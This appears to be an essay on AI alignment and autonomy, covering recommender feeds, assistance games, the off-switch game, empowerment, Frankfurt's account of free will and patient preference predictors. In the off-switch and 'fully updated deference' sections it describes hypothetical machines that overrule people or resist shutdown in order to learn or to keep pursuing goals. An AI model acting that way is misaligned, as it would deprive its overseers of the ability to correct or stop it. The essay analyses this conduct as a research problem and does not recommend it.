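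Brown is more worried that people will misunderstand why a recommender shows them certain posts. Hao's feed might be based on his living in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood with a large LGBTQ+ population, rather than on his behaviour. Brown's other imaginary user, Farah, considers herself a progressive Muslim. When her feed fills with posts aimed at conservative Muslim women, she decides that she must be behaving like one, and sees less of her conservative relatives. But the posts may be based only on her living in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain their choices.

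The platform's data might not show whether the platform had found a desire or helped to create one. Either way, Hao would click on more LGBTQ+ content afterwards, and the recommendations would look well chosen. To tell the difference, someone would need to know what he would have wanted without the recommendations, perhaps by comparing him with similar people whose feeds had been different.

### Preferences that change through interaction

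In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose that AI designers take responsibility for this kind of influence, since they can't avoid having it. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values. Second-order preferences about which motives should govern action belong to the identity layer. Any layer can change or conflict with another.

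Inverse reinforcement learning usually treats the reward function as fixed, so that only the machine's estimate of it changes. Kanwal and Tran let the preferences themselves change:

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

Here x is the state of the world, θ the person's preferences, b their beliefs, a the machine's action, and m the way the machine presents information and asks questions. The formula gives the probabilities of the world's next state and the person's next preferences and beliefs. Because these probabilities depend on m, asking one question can change the person's answer to the next.

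The machine still tries to improve the person's wellbeing, but within five limits:

- It must not create too much conflict between the layers of preference.
- The person, looking back at the end, should not wish that things had gone differently in some readily available way.
- It must not move the person's preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- It must not make factual mistakes that shape the person's preferences any worse.
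- The less sure it is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The limit on moving preferences applies both to the gap at any one time and to the sum of the gaps. Suppose a reader would normally spend 60% of her reading time on long articles, and a news app lowers this to 58% in the first week, 56% in the second and 54% in the third. The gaps are 2, 4 and 6 percentage points, which add up to 12. If the limits were 5 points for any one gap and 10 for the total, the app would break both in the third week.

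None of the limits is enough by itself. The machine helps shape the person who looks back at the end, so it could satisfy her by making her easy to please. A limit on influence makes that harder, but it can also protect preferences that the person would be better off without. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of leaving people alone is unsuitable for addiction, where preserving the person's agency may require intervention. They don't say how large the limits should be or how to measure preferences well enough to apply them, and they present the model as a sketch for others to develop. Designers would still have to decide which changes count as improvements.

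### Desires that are definite enough to serve

Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants to quit before anyone asks him, and he wants to quit whether a machine asks him to choose, name a price or fill in a questionnaire. If the machine gives him the drug anyway, it frustrates a definite desire, even if he has no settled view about which of two bets he prefers. Similarly, some men are certainly bald even though no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest.

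Slovic's evidence is compatible with people having many definite desires. His conclusion concerns decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, so it needn't apply to someone who has bought the same coffee for ten years. Economists also eliminated the reversals between bets in markets where people made repeated decisions, received feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. Whether those people discovered what they preferred or learned to settle on something, they ended up with preferences that a machine could act on.

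People can also have definite desires without a complete ranking. Someone who gives conflicting answers about how much to spend on saving a life may still want fewer deaths and lower costs. If one road safety programme prevents more deaths and costs less than another, a machine can recommend it without knowing how much the person would spend to save a life. More generally, a machine could treat a preference as settled when the person gives the same answer to different reasonable versions of the question.

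An endless set of preferences isn't necessarily beyond a machine's reach either, because a simple rule can cover infinitely many comparisons, as when someone always prefers more money to less. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a machine could ask someone to make infinitely many comparisons, so it needs some theory of what people value to choose its questions. They want machines to represent people's lasting values separately from their addictions and passing tastes, though they concede that the methods for this are still mostly theoretical.

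Li's complaint therefore still holds wherever a person has a definite desire and the machine ignores it. But people can also lack definite desires about important decisions. Slovic's examples of decisions in which people construct their preferences include careers, homes and surgery, which people might most want help with and rarely get to practise. A woman choosing between two operations may definitely want to live longer and to avoid pain, yet have no settled view of how much pain another year would be worth. A machine that asks her will help to shape her answer. Slovic reports that the philosopher Douglas MacLean raised the same difficulty about doctors, who help construct their patients' preferences when seeking their consent. MacLean thought that doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but he had no simple rules for how.

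## The case that a machine can stay uncertain instead

Some AI researchers think a machine doesn't need a complete record of a person's desires, provided that it allows for the gaps, leaves some options open and lets the person overrule it. Similarly, a doctor who can't know in advance how a patient will weigh pain against a longer life can at least avoid acting as though she knew.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Stuart Russell gives the example of a frequent-flyer programme that asks passengers whether they prefer an aisle or a window seat because it doesn't already know. He wants machines to have the same uncertainty about people's preferences in everything they do for them.

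### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward. Only the person knows the reward function, and the machine infers it as they interact. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which set out the model under that name, points out that the shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the machine a reason to learn, so designers don't have to add either aim separately. The person knows about the machine and can act in order to be understood, whereas ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were watching.

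For years researchers could solve only tiny games of this kind, because planning under so much uncertainty takes enormous computation. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tried a much larger one in a version of Minecraft. A person builds a house while an assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. The assistant estimates which block belongs in each place, predicts what the builder will do next, and searches ahead for a useful move.

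With a simulated builder, the assistant placed about 26% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. Human participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They particularly liked how it responded to correction. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others.

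So a machine can be useful before it has learned much about the goal. But the researchers gave each participant a particular house to build, so the experiment doesn't cover people who are unsure what they want or who change their minds halfway.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off. The action is worth some amount U to the person, who knows what U is. The machine doesn't know U, but its goal is a high U. If the action isn't taken, both score 0.

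*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from *Human Compatible* in which Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60.

- If Rob books at once, the expected value is the average, 10.
- If Rob does nothing, the value is 0.
- If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, and the hotel is then worth 30 to her on average. Otherwise she refuses and the value is 0. The expected value is 0.6 × 30 = 18.

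Asking is worth 8 more than booking because Alice prevents the bookings she would have disliked, which had a 40% probability and an average value of −20.

More generally, suppose the person allows the action whenever U is positive and stops it whenever U is negative. Compared with the better of acting at once and doing nothing, the machine gains:

Gain from asking = min{P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]}

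P is a probability and E is an average. For Alice's hotel, the gain is 8, the smaller of 18 and 8. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action helping and some to it harming.

Even a confident machine therefore has a reason to ask, though perhaps a tiny one. If Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely, booking at once has an expected value of 40. Asking first has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because there is a 90% chance that the hotel is worth booking, and its average value in that case is 45.

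### What the person has to get right

These gains depend on Alice giving the right answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

Neth adds a probability, ε, that Alice's answer is the wrong way round. The table applies his method to both versions of the hotel.

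| Rob's range for the hotel's value | Booking at once | Asking and obeying | Asking stops being worthwhile when ε exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 − 26ε | about 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 − 41ε | about 1.2% |

A confident machine has a reason to overrule people even if they are wrong only slightly more than one time in a hundred. Rob might mishear Alice, or she might be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. Neth thinks such misleading signals are common enough that nobody should expect machines to defer in nearly every case.

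He also distinguishes deferring to Alice from learning from her answer. If ε is 2%, asking her and obeying is worth slightly less than 40. Listening to her answer and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said.

That might be sensible if Rob's initial probabilities were good. But Neth thinks specifying the right initial probabilities may be as hard as specifying people's preferences. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, study people who make mistakes because their reasoning is limited. They find that a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about people's preferences, though Neth's example shows that uncertainty may not be enough.

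Frankfurt's unwilling addict raises a different difficulty, because his mistakes aren't random. He says yes every time a machine offers him the drug. Suppose the machine assigns a 50% chance that he is a willing addict, in which case a dose is worth 10 to him, and a 50% chance that he is an unwilling one, in which case it is worth −20. Supplying the drug then has an expected value of −5, and asking first has the same value because he will say yes either way. The machine does better by not offering the drug. The off-switch game protects people only when the answer they give when asked reflects what they would want the machine to do.

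Even a perfectly rational person may be unable to correct an uncertain machine that interprets her too literally. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. To make shape A, she must put the next block at the side. To make shape B, she can put it at the side or on top. The robot assumes that she is ignoring it and would choose between two equally good moves at random. If it starts with a probability b that she wants A, then after seeing a side block it believes this with probability:

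2b ÷ (1 + b)

If the robot starts out 25% confident in shape A, her move raises that to only 40%, so the robot finishes shape B. Putting a block on top would also have led to B. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds confident in B, she can't get shape A whatever she does with her next block.

The robot can fix this by considering why she chose that move with a helper watching. If she wanted B, she would have put the block on top to leave less doubt, so she must want A if she put it on the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in a certain class of games, a robot that reasons this way identifies the goal after one move.

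### Li's permanent uncertainty

Under Russell's second principle, a machine starts out uncertain about people's preferences. Li wants it to stay uncertain, because people keep forming new second-order volitions. Li's amendment applies directly to *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which treats the person's reward function as fixed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists changing preferences among open problems, along with the danger that machines will change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

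Li describes how his news feed case could have gone better. The app shows conservative articles less often but doesn't remove them, so a Fox News article still appears every couple of weeks. When the reader decides to read more conservative news, they open a few of these articles, and the app gradually detects the change.

It is hard to decide how uncertain a machine should be, because one that was always completely unsure what its user wanted to read would be useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their model. The machine was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

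Li first proposes a fixed minimum level of uncertainty. The news app might always be 5% uncertain about the reader's preference, which he says could mean that at least 1 article in 20 is not influenced by what the app has learned.

Staying uncertain and offering variety are different requirements. An app could be 95% sure that a reader wants liberal news and still put liberal news in all 20 places, because that would give each place the best chance of a click. Its doubt would change the feed only if the app also valued what it might learn by trying something else. Reserving a place in the feed for other news guarantees variety whatever the app believes.

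Suppose the app shows 20 articles a day and leaves one place free, which it divides evenly among ten kinds of source. A reader has just started to want one of these kinds, and opens half the articles of that kind that appear. The chance of a signal on any given day is:

1/10 × 1/2 = 1/20

The first click therefore takes 20 days on average. About 36% of such readers would still be waiting after 20 days, and about 5% after 60. A single click might be an accident, but if the app waits for three before changing the feed, the average delay is 60 days. If there are 100 kinds of source rather than ten, even the first click takes 200 days on average.

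Whether a 5% floor gives people a realistic opportunity depends heavily on how many alternatives share it. Li leaves the threshold to the people who build each machine. Showing someone an unwanted article does little harm, but filling one prescription in 20 at random could be dangerous.

### Matching uncertainty to how often people change

Li's second proposal is that a machine should work out how often a person's effective desires change, and be uncertain by the right amount at the right times. He suggests this may remove the conflict between Russell's principles, since a machine that overlooks new preferences doesn't satisfy preferences as fully as it could.

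Mathematicians study a similar choice in bandit problems, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and must decide when to play the best one so far and when to try another. He can experiment less and less if the payouts never change, but if they do, he has to keep experimenting, because the machine that was worst last month may now be the best.

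A rough calculation shows how the rate of change matters. Suppose each free place costs the reader 1 point, because the article there is usually less interesting, and each day without a newly wanted kind of news costs 5 points. With n free places a day, the first signal takes about 20/n days, and the app corrects the feed as soon as it arrives. If the reader's desires change r times a day on average, then:

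Average daily loss = n + 5r × 20/n = n + 100r/n

The loss is lowest when n is 10√r.

| How often the reader changes | Best number of free places | Average daily loss |
|---|---|---|
| Every 400 days | One every other day | 1 |
| Every 100 days | One a day | 2 |
| Every 25 days | Two a day | 4 |

Under these assumptions, Li's one free place in every 20 articles suits a reader whose desires change about once every three months. A reader whose desires change four times as often needs twice as many free places.

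Over T days with S changes, the app's total loss, or regret, at the best setting is 20√(S × T) compared with an app that always knew what the reader wanted. The best general algorithms for bandits whose rewards change S times have regret of the same form, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

If a reader changes only a few times in a lifetime, the average daily loss shrinks over time, and the app can explore less and less. But if the reader keeps changing at a steady rate, the best amount of exploration never falls to zero, which supports Li's view that a machine should always remain uncertain.

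There are also regret results for assistance games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) measures how far a person and a machine, who learn over T rounds, fall short of about 63% of what the best single joint policy would have earned in hindsight. This shortfall, or regret, grows roughly in proportion to √T if they agree on a code beforehand and to T^(3/4) if they don't, so the average per round shrinks towards zero in both cases. But that policy stays the same throughout, whereas Li wants a machine to keep up with someone whose best policy may be different next year.

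Li's second proposal also has a practical weakness, because the app has to estimate how often the reader's tastes change from the same clicks it uses for everything else. A reader who never sees conservative articles will appear to have stable tastes, so the app will explore even less. A fixed floor on exploration would prevent this, so the two proposals probably work better together than separately.

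### A machine that expects to learn everything

An uncertain machine defers to people because they know something it doesn't. Critics of assistance games point out that the machine could learn what people know and then have no further reason to defer. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out this objection. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a reply by MIRI, the AI safety organisation associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, to Russell's research group.

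In Arbital's example, a machine thinks that one of three utility functions is correct and that people know which. It starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers heading for the off switch, and concludes that the correct function must be one of the other two. The invented scores below show how it would then compare its options.

| What the machine could do | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Pursue a compromise between the two remaining functions | 40 |
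| Shut down and let people pursue the correct one | 60 |
| Avoid being shut down, find out which is correct, and pursue it | 100 |

If only the first two options existed, the machine would have a reason to allow itself to be shut down. The third gives it a reason to resist as soon as it expects to learn, even if it hasn't finished learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. In their game, the person's decision is the machine's only source of information. They say that a machine with other sources might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide.

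Giving the machine a doubt that no evidence could settle would keep it uncertain, but it would have no reason to consult the person, whose behaviour couldn't settle the doubt either. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* accepts that a machine can average out this kind of doubt and act as if it had one definite objective. If the machine in the addict's case had put the value of an unwanted dose at −8 instead of −20, the average would have been 1, and the machine would have supplied the drug every time while remaining just as unsure whether he was willing.

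Defenders of assistance games reply that a machine that really had learned everything a person wants would resist only the shutdowns that person would regret, much as parents ignore a furious toddler who tells them to go away for ever. This is a good reply only if the truth was among the possibilities the machine considered, and an off switch matters most when it wasn't. Astral Codex Ten describes an example of this failure, in which an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only what the colour is.

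*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that an error in the machine's model, such as a plus sign where there should be a minus, can stop the machine from deferring. To rule out such failures, the machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which would take an impossible amount of computation. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that the off-switch result applies only to a machine that is already trying to serve people's interests, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. The paper proposes altering a machine's goals, whatever they are, so that the machine accepts updates to them.

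Li's amendment answers part of the objection, because if people never stop changing, there will always be more to learn about them. This gives the machine a reason to keep watching people, but not a reason to obey them. It might even resist being switched off so that it could keep tracking what they want.

### Widening people's options

A machine could also help people without working out what they want. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) note in *AvE* that inferring someone's goal is hard when there are many possible goals or nobody can list them. Their machine instead tries to increase the person's empowerment, or how much control the person's actions give them over what happens next. In the simplest case, where each action has one predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes they could bring about. A reader who can open articles from four kinds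 of source has 2 bits of empowerment, and one with eight kinds has 3.

A news app designed this way would have an incentive to keep conservative articles available to someone who had never opened one. Empowerment is often too slow to calculate exactly, so Du and colleagues used a faster substitute and demonstrated it with people operating a simulated machine by remote control.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that a machine that maximises people's empowerment guarantees them a minimum level of reward on average. The proof assumes that the machine looks far enough ahead, that people act to maximise some reward function, and that every reward function within a given range is equally likely. Because the average covers all these possible goals, the guarantee does not extend to any one person's particular goal. For example, a robot might clear the way to nine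 rooms but leave a box in front of the tenth, where its owner wants to go.

Assistance games and empowerment can be compatible. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a machine in an assistance game will take empowering actions even when it has no information about a person's preferences. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe their block-building robot as maximally empowering because the person can communicate and achieve either goal regardless of the robot's initial beliefs.

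Empowerment is well suited to desires that a person has not acted on. A machine that keeps a piano in the house helps a woman who has always wanted to play, even if it hasn't detected this desire. Empowerment is much less suited to effective desires that a person does not want to have. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner preferred a menu with only salad, even when she could resist the burger. Adding the burger raises her empowerment from 0 bits to 1, so a machine that maximised her empowerment at lunchtime would put it back on the menu. For the same reason, it would ensure the unwilling addict always had a dealer's number.

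Designers could also count the power to remove an option as worth protecting. The diner could then choose a vegetarian restaurant in the morning. But the machine would have to decide whether to protect that choice or her freedom to order a burger at noon, and to decide well it would need information about which desire she wants to act on.

### Desires that people can't or won't signal

Exploration gives people a chance to act on a desire, but some people won't take it. Suppose a reader sincerely wants to read more conservative news but opens something else whenever the app shows it. The app starts with a 50% probability that the reader wants more conservative news. It assumes that readers who do would open half of these articles, and that other readers would open 1 in 50. After five unopened articles, the probability falls to about 3%. Exploration has replaced the app's initial uncertainty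 about the reader's second-order volition with a wrong estimate that is close to certainty.

The same could happen to the man who never rings his brother. If his phone suggested the call every Sunday and he always scrolled past, a machine that relied on this evidence would soon stop suggesting it. Exploration could also make his late-night video watching worse. While testing unfamiliar videos, an app may come across a kind he finds even harder to stop watching at one in the morning, and it will count his viewing as a success.

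Other people could signal a desire but choose not to. A woman who shares an account with her husband might avoid opening anything about divorce. The app would learn nothing from showing her an article on the subject, and if it explored only to learn, it would eventually replace such articles with something she might click on. With a fixed floor, she would still occasionally see a headline about where to get advice, and could look it up on another device without the app detecting her interest.

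## Whether the gap matters for autonomy

A machine that misses one of a person's desires threatens their autonomy when it has some power over what happens to them and acts as though the desire didn't exist. Missing the desire isn't enough by itself. Our neighbours know very little about our desires, and we can still run our own lives without telling them. Li's two cases meet both conditions, but they involve three kinds of interference, which affect autonomy in different ways.

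### Three kinds of interference

The news app drops conservative sources and so removes options that the reader has come to want. The drug machine feeds a desire that the addict does not want to have. In the worse version, it also takes over the action, putting the drug into his body before he can choose.

All three have milder everyday forms. A streaming service can stop listing the foreign films that a viewer keeps meaning to try. An app can queue up another video at midnight for a man who wishes he were asleep, and a shopping assistant can reorder his wine without asking.

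Some of these losses are small. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, point out that interference matters more when more is at stake. They borrow the philosopher Charles Taylor's contrast between restricting someone's religion and making them stop at a red light, which hardly counts as a violation of autonomy. A reader who can easily open other news sites loses little when one app drops a newspaper. Laitinen and Sahlgren also argue that AI systems can't literally respect or disrespect anyone, because they aren't moral agents, and that the duties belong to the people who design and use them.

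### Freedom of action or freedom of the will

Li says his cases violate freedom of the will because a machine can stop people from acting on the desire they want to act on. But someone can have the will they want and still be unable to carry it out.

Suppose the reader opens the app to look for a Fox News article, scrolls for ten minutes and finds none. The reader is acting on the desire they wanted to act on, so nothing is wrong with their will, but the article isn't there. Frankfurt would call this a loss of freedom of action, like finding a door locked. The case also fails Sider's test for freedom of action, because the reader's will has changed but what they end up reading has not.

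Li's conclusion is more plausible if the new desire is weak. It might be strong enough to make the reader tap a headline but too weak to make them leave the app and search elsewhere. The reader would have tapped a conservative headline if the feed had shown one, but instead goes back to the *Guardian* and regrets it. By raising the effort needed to act on the new desire, the app has changed which desire moves the reader, and so has affected the reader's will.

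Feeding an unwanted desire can damage the will more directly, although Li's addict is a poor example. If his craving is irresistible, like that of Frankfurt's addicts, he had lost his freedom of the will before the machine arrived. The machine may prolong his addiction, but it also makes it easier for him to act on his effective desire.

The man who scrolls late at night is a better example. Suppose, on an invented scale, that his desire to sleep has a strength of 5 and his desire to keep watching has a strength of 4, so he goes to bed. If the app then finds videos that raise his desire to keep watching to 6, he stays up, moved by a desire he would rather not act on. He still has his freedom of action, because he has all the options he had before and nothing would stop him putting the phone down if he willed it, but the app has taken away some of his freedom of the will.

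When the machine takes over the action, the addict gets the drug whatever he wants. Suppose his craving fades overnight and in the morning his desire to refrain wins. He now has the will he has always wanted, but the machine drugs him anyway, so his main loss is again freedom of action. Li quotes Frankfurt's description of someone without freedom of the will as a "passive bystander to the forces that move him", but Frankfurt was describing someone estranged from his own desires, whereas this man is a bystander to a machine.

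| Interference | Freedom of action | Freedom of the will | Would knowing all the person's desires prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing options | Reduced | Usually intact, unless the extra effort lets another desire win | Yes, if the machine gave weight to the new desire |
| Feeding an unwanted desire | Intact | Reduced if the person could otherwise have resisted | Yes, if the machine gave priority to second-order volitions |
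| Taking over the action | Lost | Not directly affected | Not necessarily |

The last row matters because a machine could also take over the action of a *willing* addict. He wants the drug and wants to want it, and the machine has captured all of his desires, yet he no longer has any part in deciding whether he takes it. If this makes him less autonomous, learning more about his desires won't solve the problem.

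### Why second-order desires should count

Damage to freedom of the will matters for autonomy only if second-order desires have some special claim to represent the person, and Watson doubts that they have one. In "Free Agency" (1975), he suggests that the important distinction is between what people want and what they value. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with his racquet. He can reject the urge without having a desire about his desires, because he sees nothing worthwhile in hitting anyone. For Watson, people's values are what they would defend, in a calm and honest moment, as part of a good life. Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, similarly suggests that people can exercise autonomy by evaluating courses of action, as well as by identifying with some of their desires and rejecting others.

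A machine that followed Watson would ask the late-night scroller whether his evening had been worth spending that way, rather than which desire he wanted to act on. The two answers would usually match, but not always. A student dancing at three in the morning before an exam may think that revising would be better and still be wholeheartedly glad to be dancing. Watson later acknowledged that people can fully embrace something they don't judge to be best, so his account also needs an explanation of what makes a choice a person's own.

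Frankfurt first answered the regress of higher-order desires by saying that people can identify decisively with a desire, which critics found arbitrary. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), he compared this to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures could keep checking it forever, but she has a good reason to stop once she is confident that further checks would give the same answer.

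MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II*, a set of lecture notes, questions whether this model suits people in conflict, who have to embrace one desire and reject another. Frankfurt describes this as a decision and doesn't analyse it in terms of desires. If he is right, even a complete list of an addict's desires would leave out the addict's decision about which desire he embraces. A machine could record that decision once he had made it, but it couldn't make it for him.

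The hardest objection concerns second-order desires that someone else has implanted. Suppose a machine finds that an addict is unhappy with his craving and shows him cheerful stories about drug-takers until he is glad to have it. The machine has closed the gap between the will he has and the will he wants, and on Frankfurt's account he now takes the drug of his own free will. Most people would say the machine had made him less autonomous.

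Frankfurt accepts this consequence. He thinks it matters whether people identify with their desires, not how they came to do so. His defenders add that nobody chooses the desires they start life with. Parents, schools and natural selection shape all of us, and if influences beyond our control ruled out autonomy, nobody would be autonomous.

But some influences seem worse than others. The philosopher John Christman proposes asking whether people would accept the way they acquired a desire if they understood and reflected on it. A woman who learns that she loves music because her parents sang to her will probably be pleased. The addict may be furious when he hears about the stories. The test isn't foolproof, because a sufficiently thorough manipulator could arrange for him not to mind. But it explains why a machine must not only match a person's second-order volitions but also have left them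 alone, or influenced them in ways the person could accept.

### Being served and governing oneself

Suppose a machine has a complete record of an unwilling addict's desires, including which ones he endorses, and has never tampered with those desires. One night, while he sleeps, it gives him a medicine that permanently removes his craving. He wakes up with the will he wants. Frankfurt allows that people can have freedom of the will because of forces beyond their control, so he could say that the machine has given it to this man. Still, the man did nothing to bring this about, and nobody asked for his consent.

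On some views of autonomy, this is a serious omission. Laitinen and Sahlgren treat the exercise of autonomy as one of its parts, along with the capacity for it, self-respect and respect from others. Someone who can run her own life but never does is therefore not fully autonomous, however well things turn out for her.

Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, makes a related criticism of Russell based on Immanuel Kant's idea of autonomy. For Kant, people are autonomous because they can act for reasons, above all moral ones, and needn't follow their inclinations. Wright thinks a machine should interpret people's actions as efforts to act autonomously rather than to satisfy their preferences.

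Wright imagines declining a medical treatment because she fears the pain, even though she knows the treatment would be better for her overall. She says the economic view of choice that Russell favours has to treat her refusal as a mistake that better information would correct. She thinks it more plausible that she has the information and is giving in to fear. A preference-satisfying machine might decide that she "really" wants the treatment, and force or manipulate her into having it. A Kantian machine would first respect her refusal, and only then help her overcome her fear.

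Wright is too hard on economists here. Gul and Pesendorfer's model covers people who knowingly give in to temptation, and Evans and colleagues built a program to recognise them. But better models make Wright's worry more pressing. A machine that could distinguish fear from considered judgement would have stronger evidence that the patient wanted the treatment, and so a stronger reason to overrule her. In Frankfurt's terms, her fear may well have produced an unwanted effective desire. A machine that always followed her second-order volitions would then treat her against her will, in the ordinary sense.

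In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) objects to making preferences the measure of what is good for people. Preferences may rest on prejudice or false information, and people in oppressive circumstances may have learned to want very little. He argues that ethics includes reflecting on what our preferences should be. Russell's ambitions are more modest than this criticism suggests. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* quotes him as saying that he talks about preferences rather than values because he isn't asking machines to resolve moral dilemmas, only to bring him the right pizza and not destroy humanity by accident.

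Tasioulas has another argument, which applies even to preferences that nobody would criticise. If wellbeing were only pleasure or satisfied preferences, a government could provide it by putting a happiness drug in the water supply. He thinks people live well by successfully taking part in worthwhile activities, which they can't do passively. The same objection applies to feeding the willing addict his drug through a tube.

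Choosing can be one of these activities. When someone picks a career, Tasioulas says, some options may be better than others without any one being best. People express and develop their characters by choosing among the good options. If a machine enrolled a woman in teacher training because it had correctly predicted her choice, she would get the career but lose the chance to express and develop her character by choosing it herself.

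He doesn't think this applies to everything. With a cancer diagnosis, accuracy may be all that matters, and patients may not care whether a person or a machine made it. With a criminal sentence, he thinks people also have reason to care who decides and how. Getting the right result may therefore be enough when someone orders a pizza, but far from enough when they choose how to live.

### Predicting what patients would choose

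Doctors face a version of this problem when patients can't decide for themselves. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that between a quarter and a third of hospitalised adults lack the capacity to decide when key medical decisions arise. Someone else, often a relative, then tries to choose as the patient would have chosen, which ethicists call substituted judgement. In studies using hypothetical cases, these surrogates misjudged the patient's wishes about a third of the time.

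The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed helping surrogates with a patient preference predictor, which would estimate a patient's wishes from facts such as age, education and religion. Critics replied that relying on statistics about similar people doesn't respect the particular patient. Brian Earp and colleagues then proposed a personalised version, a language model trained further on the patient's own emails, posts and medical records. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* distinguishes two standards that such software might have to meet. The first requires only the right answer, while the second also requires reaching it by the right means, for example by using only information that the patient would consider relevant.

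Early results on accuracy are promising. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss survey participants to test several ways of building a preference predictor. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, report that the software was right up to 70.6% of the time, which is about equal to or better than typical estimates for human surrogates.

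They also discuss language models that other researchers built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. These models predicted people's answers to a social survey about 85% as well as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This is impressive, but it means the models matched fewer than 85% of the answers. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the models would have matched 68%. The survey also wasn't about medical treatment.

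In *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, Annoni (2024) argues that even a perfect predictor wouldn't respect an incapacitated patient's autonomy, because respecting autonomy involves more than delivering the right treatment. He thinks predictors may still be worth having, because using them could honour a patient's identity and make decisions less distressing for surrogates.

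Annoni's argument relies on a placebo case, which Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*. Suppose a doctor reasonably believes that a competent patient would be happy to receive a placebo without knowing it. If acting on a patient's presumed values were enough to respect their autonomy, the doctor could give it secretly. Since doing so is plainly wrong, Annoni concludes that acting on presumed values isn't enough for incapacitated patients either.

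Earp and colleagues reply that deceiving competent patients undermines a choice they can make for themselves, whereas unconscious patients have no current choice to undermine. Following the values unconscious patients used to hold is still closer to respecting their autonomy than relying only on other people's views of their best interests, because respect for autonomy "exists on a spectrum". Earp and colleagues add that if only explicit consent to a specific treatment counted, emergency care for unconscious people and many repeat prescriptions would violate patients' autonomy.

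This is a good defence of using predictors for people who can't choose, but it doesn't justify a machine acting on predictions about people who can. *What you believe you want, may not be what the algorithm knows* (2023) warns that doctors might eventually be tempted to use predictors to overrule competent patients.

Funer and Hempeler explain why correctly predicting a person's choice differs from that person making it. They draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued that people who write an advance directive, a document setting out their wishes for future care, make a decision and authorise others to carry it out, as well as providing evidence of what they want. Similarly, a pollster who knows how you will vote hasn't voted for you. Funer and Hempeler would therefore rather use predictors to help people write directives. The software could suggest what someone might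 want, and that person could accept, change or reject the suggestion.

People who never write directives may also be harder to predict. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* reports that people are more likely to change their minds about treatment decisions they haven't written down. The patients who most need a predictor may thus be those whose past preferences are least reliable. Surrogates also don't necessarily want the patient's preferences to settle the matter. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using the software, but a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made.

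A predictor also has to aim at the right desires. Earp and colleagues want theirs to find the treatment that best fits the patient's deeper values, even if fear or weakness of will would have led the patient to choose something else. For example, they wouldn't withhold intravenous medicine just because a morbid fear of needles had once stopped the patient from consenting to it.

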